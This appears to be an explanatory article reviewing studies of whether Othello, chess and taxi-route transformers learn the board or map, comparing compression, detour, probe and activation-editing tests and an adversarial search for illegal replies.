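A tiny board shows the calculation. It has two columns, A and B, with room for two discs each. After the moves AB, each column holds one disc. After AA, column A is full and column B is empty. Two moves remain in both cases. Suppose a model behaves like this:

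| Continuation | Rules, after AB | Rules, after AA | Model, after AB | Model, after AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | legal | illegal | accepts | rejects |
| B | legal | legal | accepts | accepts |
| BA | legal | illegal | accepts | accepts |
| BB | illegal | legal | accepts | rejects |

The rules' boundary contains A and BA. The model separates the histories on A but not on BA, so its recall is 1/2. The model's own boundary contains A and BB. A is in the rules' boundary too, but the rules allow BB only after the other history, so precision is also 1/2.

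For two histories that lead to the same position, the rules' boundary is empty. Recall is then undefined, and the compression score is a precision, which counts as 1 if the model's boundary is empty too. The uniform guesser accepts everything after every history, so it has a perfect compression score, but its recall in the distinction test is 0. A compression score therefore means little without the distinction scores.

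### Results for two Othello networks

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the championship and synthetic versions of Othello-GPT:

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also ran a test with detours. While the network generates a game, a program sometimes replaces its move with another legal one. A random detour picks a legal move at random, and an adversarial one picks the legal move that the network ranks lowest. The score is the share of games that stay valid.

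| Chance of a detour at each move | Championship, random | Championship, adversarial | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The drop at 1% is worse than it looks, because about 55% of 60-move games would contain no detour and should stay valid. If they did, a total of 0.66 means that only about a quarter of the games with a detour stayed valid. The perfect score without detours may also mean little. If the network always played its top move from the starting position, it would play the same game every time, and the score would describe only that game.

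Vafa and colleagues write that existing metrics "show both models performing similarly". This is hard to accept, because the error rates Li and colleagues originally measured, 5.17% and 0.01%, differ by a factor of about 500. The other existing method, reading the board from a network's internal activations, had error rates of 9.4% and 1.7% at best. The two networks look similar only when compared with an untrained one, whose top move was nearly always illegal.

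Error rates over two generated moves in a row also differ between the training sets. A network of the same kind, trained by Yuan and Søgaard, made errors 28.1% of the time after championship training and 5.2% after synthetic training. Here the compression score does not distinguish the championship network from the untrained one, because it is 0.00 for both.

The detour results are the most useful addition. They come from an ordinary whole-game legality test with unusual moves mixed in, which needs no threshold. They show that the championship network makes many more errors once a game leaves the paths strong players follow.

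### The threshold and the length of the continuation

Balogh and Jelasity object that the probability threshold is ad hoc. The threshold is a particular problem for a network that imitates strong players, because such a network may give a legal but poor move a probability near 0.01. If the move has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, the pair fails the compression test even though the network's predictions for the two histories are almost identical. The untrained network's score of 0.00 may have a similar cause. Its 60 probabilities are probably all near 1/60, or 0.017, so small fluctuations could push some of them below the threshold.

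The compression test is also very strict. Random games diverge quickly, so a board that appears in two of 1,000 games probably comes from about the first ten moves. That leaves about 50 moves in each of the 30 continuations, or 1,500 moves to check. If each move had an independent 0.3% chance of falling below the threshold, the pair would pass about 1% of the time. A network can therefore behave fairly consistently and still score near zero. To score 0.98, the synthetic network had to be almost perfectly consistent.

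The test positions also favour the synthetic network, because they come from random games like those it was trained on. Many of them are out of distribution for the championship network.

Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold, but only for a different task, in which networks learned to give directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each "move" is a turn in one of eight compass directions, and it is legal if a street leads that way. These are the results for the network trained on random routes:

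| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a very low threshold the network accepts nearly everything, like the uniform guesser, so compression rises and recall falls sharply. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network has an incoherent picture of the city at every threshold. No row is perfect, but the picture seems much better judging by 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 than by the 0.46 at their chosen threshold.

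Tests of single moves can also miss errors in the taxi network. In the main experiment, its top choice was a legal turn almost 100% of the time. Its compression score was 100% when the continuations were one turn long, but 50% when they ran to the end of the ride. Vafa and colleagues interpret the lower score as a failure to recognise that two routes have reached the same intersection.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute that reading. They examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. They then kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although they could still read the correct intersection after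 both routes in 99.8% of cases. Illegal turns became more common as the score fell.

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network has an accurate map but loses track of its position later in the ride, especially when it has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, a situation that training rides almost never included. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for the correct intersection after every turn, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Many pairs still failed, so a weak signal may not be the whole explanation. Even so, a failed compression test doesn't show that a model has confused the two positions it starts from, because the failure may come from a mistake many moves later.

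A follow-up with the same taxi data gives better support for the claim that next-move legality misses real differences. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, compared four training methods, including their own, NextLat, which also trains a network to predict its next internal state:

| Training method | Legal next turns | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
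|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns ahead (MTP) | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several turns ahead (JTP) | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Next-turn legality doesn't distinguish these networks, and compression scores don't predict how well they handle detours. The JTP network had half the compression score of the network trained only on the next turn but did slightly better with detours. The first two networks had almost the same compression score but differed by ten percentage points with detours.

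Balogh and Jelasity also object that the tests apply only if a finite automaton can describe the rules, which Vafa and colleagues name as their main limitation. This matters little for board games such as chess and Othello, which have a finite number of positions. An examiner needs only a program that plays moves and lists the legal ones, not a written-out automaton. Finding two histories that reach the same board is a bigger practical difficulty, because different games seldom reach the same position after the opening.

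### Asking for the exact board

A more direct test is to have the network output the position itself. In *Chess-World-Model*, a benchmark built from 10 million Lichess games, a network reads the moves and outputs 75 labels after each move. The labels cover everything in a FEN description, including the castling rights and the two move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right. In the earlier example with the rook moves, a network that ignored the lost castling rights would fail immediately instead of five moves later.

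The benchmark compares a transformer, the usual design for language models, with three recurrent networks, which update a running summary after each move. The largest versions each have roughly 40 million parameters.

| Network | Human games | Random games cut to human length | Full random games | Full random games, ignoring move counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.10% |
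| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.64% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.01% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.43% |

On human games, accuracy was still between 99.93% and 99.98% on positions that never occurred in training, so memorised positions don't explain the results. Performance dropped modestly on random games shortened to the same length as the human games. It dropped much more on the full random games, but these averaged 328 moves, counting each side's moves separately, compared with 69 for the human games. Mamba-3 tracked 99.76% of human games without error, 89.38% of the shortened random games and 10.83% of the full ones.

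An exact match can be too strict for a question about legal moves because it includes the move counters, which matter for certain draws but not for how the pieces may move. In the last column, which leaves the counters out, Gated DeltaNet rises from last place to second.

These networks were trained on the correct position after every move, so their scores don't show what a policy trained only on moves keeps track of. The networks also don't choose moves, and a network that tracks the board perfectly could still make an illegal move, such as moving a bishop like a knight.

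Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, came closer to testing a policy. They took networks trained to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The output boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on an incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks were recovering "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. This is possible in Othello because a disc's colour affects which moves are legal only if the disc lies on a line that the player could capture.

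In another experiment, they assigned random labels to boards and trained the networks on a few examples. The networks were more likely to give different boards the same label when those boards had the same legal moves. This suggests that the networks had learned to group positions by what a player can do next. Such grouping doesn't rule out a correct picture of the game, however. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network represented intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, but they could still tell nearly all of the intersections apart from these representations. The similarity also helped keep the network's moves legal, because when it mistook one intersection for another, the two often allowed the same turns.

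## Searching for the game that makes the policy fail

A legality rate is an average over test positions, so a few failures among thousands hardly change it. But a single failure after a valid history shows that the policy is unsound, so an examiner can search for one instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. The adversarial detours of Vafa and colleagues were a step toward this kind of search. Balogh and Jelasity built a program that looks directly for moves that cause a chess model to reply illegally.

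The program plays White and the model plays Black, always choosing its top-ranked move. White's moves are always legal, so the history stays valid until the model breaks a rule. The *attack success rate* is the share of games in which the model makes an illegal move or wrongly signals that the game is over.

### Five ways to choose White's moves

Let s be the history so far, and let sa be the same history followed by White's move a. The strongest opponent, which Balogh and Jelasity call the Illegal Move Oracle, plays:

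a* = argmax_{a ∈ W(s)} max_{b ∉ W(sa)} M(b|sa)

For each legal White move, the program finds the model's most likely illegal reply. It then plays the move for which that reply has the highest probability. Suppose White has three legal moves, and the most likely illegal reply has a probability of 0.02 after the first, 0.10 after the second and 0.30 after the third. The program plays the third, and the model moves illegally if no legal reply has a probability of 0.30 or more.

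This rule can miss an immediate failure. Suppose that after one White move, the model gives its most likely illegal reply a probability of 0.40 and its most likely legal reply 0.50, while after another move it gives them 0.30 and 0.20. The program plays the first move because 0.40 is higher than 0.30, and the model replies legally, although the second move would have produced an illegal reply.

The other four opponents choose among the legal moves differently:

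- The board-state opponent picks the move after which a classifier makes the largest error when it tries to read the board from the model's activations.
- The unlikely-move opponent picks the move to which the model gives the lowest probability, as in the adversarial detours.
- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The own-move opponent picks the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model in effect plays both sides while the program corrects White's illegal moves.

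Balogh and Jelasity tested 24 models, one for each combination of six training sets and four training methods. Three sets held random games. The other three held 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games between Stockfish and engines of varying strength, and 16 million Lichess games, respectively. The models learned to predict either the next move or all the legal moves, with or without also reporting the board. Each model faced each opponent from 1,000 openings taken from the model's training games. The openings were ten moves long, counting each side's moves separately.

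### A safe-looking model and a random opening

None of the models was sound, but they failed at very different rates. The table gives attack success rates for two next-move prediction models, one trained on 10 million random games and the other on the Lichess games. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the increases that Balogh and Jelasity report.

| Opponent | Random-game model | Lichess model | Lichess model after 60 random moves |
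|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move | 97.2% | about 38.5% | 86.4% |
| Board-state | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Unlikely-move | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Own-move | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

The 97.2% includes the 44.5% of games in which the random-game model made an illegal move and the 50.2% in which it wrongly announced the end. Balogh and Jelasity do not explain the remaining 2.5%. A false ending also breaks the rules, but it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know how the pieces move.

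The Lichess model seems much safer when it starts from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its preference for good moves kept the games close to its training data. They tested this by replacing the openings with random legal moves, and the strongest opponent's success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Part of this rise may come from longer games, since these begin up to 50 moves later than the others.

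Playing strength may also have made the Lichess model look safer. Its games against the random opponent lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 107 for the random-game model, probably because it soon gave checkmate. It therefore made about 25 replies per game, compared with 53 for the random-game model. Dividing the attack success rates by these numbers gives roughly 0.4% and 1.3% per reply. By this rough measure, the random-game model failed about three times as often as the Lichess model, compared with about six times as often when measured per game.

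The strongest opponent doesn't always expose the most failures. When Balogh and Jelasity let the Lichess model play both sides without correcting it, 42.7% of games failed, slightly more than against the illegal-move opponent. Mistakes by either side count in this test, and the model often announces the end of the game too early.

### How 99.86% and 97.2% can both be true

On unseen test games, the random-game model moved legally 99.86% of the time. Its games against the strongest opponent lasted about 51.5 moves after the opening, so it made about 26 moves in each. An illegal move occurred in 44.5% of these games, compared with the roughly 3.6% expected if errors had occurred independently at the test-game rate of 0.14%.

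The opponent examines many more positions than the model has to play. With about 30 legal moves on each turn, it looks at some 780 positions over 26 turns. Suppose that 0.14% of those positions lead to an illegal reply, independently of one another, and that the opponent always finds them. The share of games with an illegal move would then be:

1 − 0.9986⁷⁸⁰ ≈ 66%

Searching among ordinary positions could therefore produce 44.5% even if none were unusually hard. This calculation is simplified. Errors cluster in similar positions, which lowers the figure, and White's strange moves lead away from ordinary play, which probably raises it.

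The opponent changes how often the model faces each kind of position, but not the model's error rate in each kind. The ordinary rate therefore better predicts how the model will do in games like those in the test, while the attack success rate is a better measure of how easily someone with access to the model's probabilities can make it fail. The search is fast enough to run on many games. In one timing of the random-game model, the strongest opponent took about 29 seconds per game on a single H100 processor, compared with 1.5 seconds for the unlikely-move opponent.

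### Games longer than any in training

The Lichess model trained towards all legal moves played legally 99.98% of the time on test games, compared with 99.85% for the model trained to predict the next move. But against the random opponent, it failed in 91.4% of games, compared with only 10.7% for the next-move model.

Game length probably explains most of this difference. Balogh and Jelasity removed every game of more than 150 moves from the training sets. Their plots of attack success against move number show that many models suddenly became unreliable once a game passed that length, especially models trained on large sets with all legal moves as the target. These models learn no preference for good moves, so little in their training favours finishing a game quickly. The Lichess version's games against the random opponent lasted about 132 moves on average after the ten-move opening.

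The types of failure fit this explanation. Of all games, 91.4% failed, including 15.1% because of illegal moves and 1.6% because of false endings. The failures in the other 74.7% are unexplained. Many may have been malformed outputs after move 150, such as a destination square with no starting square, but Balogh and Jelasity do not say.

They conclude from the sudden collapse that the models don't use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of game length. This may go too far, because the 24 models follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each place in the input. The vectors for places beyond the end of the longest training game receive no training, so they could disrupt a model that had otherwise learned the rules.

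Results from a second set of 24 models partly support this objection. These models follow the LLaMA design, which instead encodes position by rotating the activations. Some of them, most clearly those trained towards all legal moves, could still move legally after move 150. But the LLaMA models made most of their errors before move 150, and the strongest opponent defeated the Lichess version trained towards all legal moves in 99.6% of games. The limit on game length therefore explains some of the high attack rates, but not the general lack of soundness.

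A fairer comparison of training methods would count only failures before move 150. Where nearly every game ends in failure, average game length is a rough substitute. Against the strongest opponent, models trained on 10 million random games lasted an average of 51.5 moves after the opening when trained to predict the next move, and 81.4 when trained towards all legal moves. With 500,000 random games, the averages were 20.9 and 18.7. Training towards all legal moves seems to delay failure when there is enough data. Average length is a poor measure for the Lichess model that predicts the next move, because many of its short games probably end in checkmate instead of failure.

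### Reading the board from hidden activations

A history model can fail because it has tracked the board incorrectly or because it has misapplied a rule. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures by type. Moving from an empty square or moving the opponent's piece clearly suggests an incorrect picture of the board. But the most common errors always included two types that could come from either cause: choosing a piece that could not move, and a mixed group of mistakes such as jumping over pieces or moving the king next to the other king.

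Researchers look for the model's picture of the board with probes, small classifiers that take the network's hidden activations as input. A linear probe for one square computes:

p = softmax(Wh)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network and W is a matrix the probe learns. In chess, p gives a probability for each of 13 possibilities, which are the six types of white piece, the six types of black piece and an empty square.

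A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained probes on a 16-layer network that had learned from 16 million Lichess games. The probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. Empty squares also make high scores easier to reach. Balogh and Jelasity's probe for their Lichess model was right on 97.0% of all squares, but on 91.8% when they counted only squares that held a piece or that the probe predicted held one.

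Even a perfect probe would not show that the network uses the board to choose its moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats probes mainly as evidence that information is present, and edits to the activations mainly as evidence that the model uses it. To make an edit, researchers choose a board that differs from the true one in one square and change the activations to represent that board, keeping the input history the same. They then check whether the predicted moves are legal on the new board.

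Li and colleagues did this with the Othello-GPT network trained on random games, including 1,000 cases with boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg obtained similar results in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by adding a single vector at each layer. They found that the network represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as black or white.

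| Edit to Othello-GPT | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The error count is closely related to R-precision. If the edited board allows R legal moves, the researchers take the network's top R moves and add the number of illegal moves in that list to the number of legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts twice, and an average of 0.12 means about one mistake in every 17 boards.

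*MetaOthello* (2026) extended these results to networks trained on more than one version of Othello's rules, and found that edits based on a probe for one version worked nearly as well on games of another. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edited several squares at once and still found almost no errors, but they tried a range of edit strengths for each test case, which makes success more likely than using a single fixed strength.

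These experiments support the two-step procedure that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then computes the legal moves from it. But this can't be the whole mechanism, because Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough. Even so, edits to the board representation late in the game worked, with an average of 0.112 errors.

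Karvonen's edits provide similar evidence for chess. On each of 5,000 boards, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, erased it from the activations and sampled five new moves. With the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the board with that piece removed, compared with 40.5% without the edit. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, also report an 88% success rate for chess edits made with linear probes.

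Only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only on the edited board, for example because a queen moved to the square that the erased pawn had occupied. The edit therefore changed what other pieces could do. This is better evidence that the network used the board than the rise in Karvonen's legality rate alone, because an edit that only stopped the network from moving the erased piece would also have raised that rate.

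### Why another study found almost no causal link

Balogh and Jelasity reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They write in their abstract that the board states they extracted ["have no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models"]. The board-state opponent often did worse than random play, although it did make the probes less accurate. Training the random-game model to also report the board raised its probe's accuracy from 95.5% of squares to almost 100%, but the strongest opponent still succeeded in 97.6% of games.

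They also compared two gradients for each history. One is the direction of change in the last layer's activations that would most increase the probe's error, and the other is the direction that would most increase the move predictor's error. If both used the same information, the directions should overlap. Their average cosine distance, which is 1 for perpendicular directions, was between 0.966 and 1.000 in all 24 models, so the probe and the move predictor were using nearly independent parts of the last layer.

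The illegal replies forced by the board-state opponent support the same conclusion. For the random-game model, only 14.4% of them would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The rest were illegal on that board too, so errors in it can't explain them. The share that would have been legal was higher for models trained on less data, reaching 38.6% for the next-move model trained on 500,000 random games, so misplaced pieces may explain more of the errors in weaker models.

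The two sets of results may describe different stages of the calculation. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, immediately before the model produces its move. Karvonen edited one layer at a time in an eight-layer network and found that the effect depended greatly on the layer:

| Layer edited | Legal moves on the edited board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
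| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 (last) | 42.5% |

An edit at the last layer did almost nothing, presumably because the network had already used the board to work out its move. The board could still be readable in the last layer without affecting the output. The near-independence that Balogh and Jelasity found there therefore doesn't rule out a causal role for the board in the middle layers. Karvonen's network wrote moves in a different notation, so the comparison is not exact. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models would test this explanation directly.

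The results show that an accurate probe is poor evidence of soundness, because a probe can read the board almost perfectly from a model that still fails in nearly every game against an adversarial opponent.

### What happens inside the network after an illegal move

A network might also react to an illegal move that someone else has made. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, replaced one move in an Othello game with an illegal one and examined Othello-GPT's activations. A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, so the activations contained information about legality.

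They also tried a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. If z_t is the list of activations after move t, the step length is:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at the same point in 2,000 legal games. It gives a high score when the four steps starting at move t are shorter, relative to those games, than the four before them. Its AUROC for illegal moves was about 0.68. This rose to about 0.75 when Cao and colleagues measured the steps in the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations with a small number of active features.

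An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for a useful alarm. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 65.8% of illegal moves but also flagged 31.7% of legal ones. When Othello-GPT sampled 1,000 games, 885 were legal throughout, which implies that about 0.2% of its moves were illegal. At that rate, only about one flagged move in 230 would be illegal.

The detector may do even worse on the network's own mistakes. Cao and colleagues inserted moves chosen at random from those that broke a given rule, whereas a network's own illegal moves are ones it assigned some probability. The detector's window also includes later moves copied from the original game, which may no longer be legal after the change. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and the results don't show that the network uses this signal to avoid illegal moves.

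### When the search finds nothing

A model may be unsound even if no attack succeeds. With a fixed opponent and greedy move choice, each opening leads to only one game. If 1,000 randomly chosen openings produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.3% for similar openings against that opponent. This limit would not apply to other opponents or to histories these games never reach. Balogh and Jelasity's opponents always played White, so their attacks searched only for failures when the model played Black.

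The best opponent depends on the model, and a low success rate may reflect a poor choice of opponent. In one variant, the opponent maximised the total probability of illegal replies instead of the probability of the most likely one. Its success rate against the Lichess model was 48.1%, about ten percentage points higher than the original's. But against the model trained towards all legal moves on 10 million random games, it did slightly worse than the original, with 96.7% instead of 99.2%.

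All 48 models are GPT-2 or LLaMA transformers that receive only the move history. A policy that receives the board position doesn't have to reconstruct it, so its failure rate could be quite different. The same search would work on such a policy, since the opponent needs only the legal moves and the policy's probabilities.
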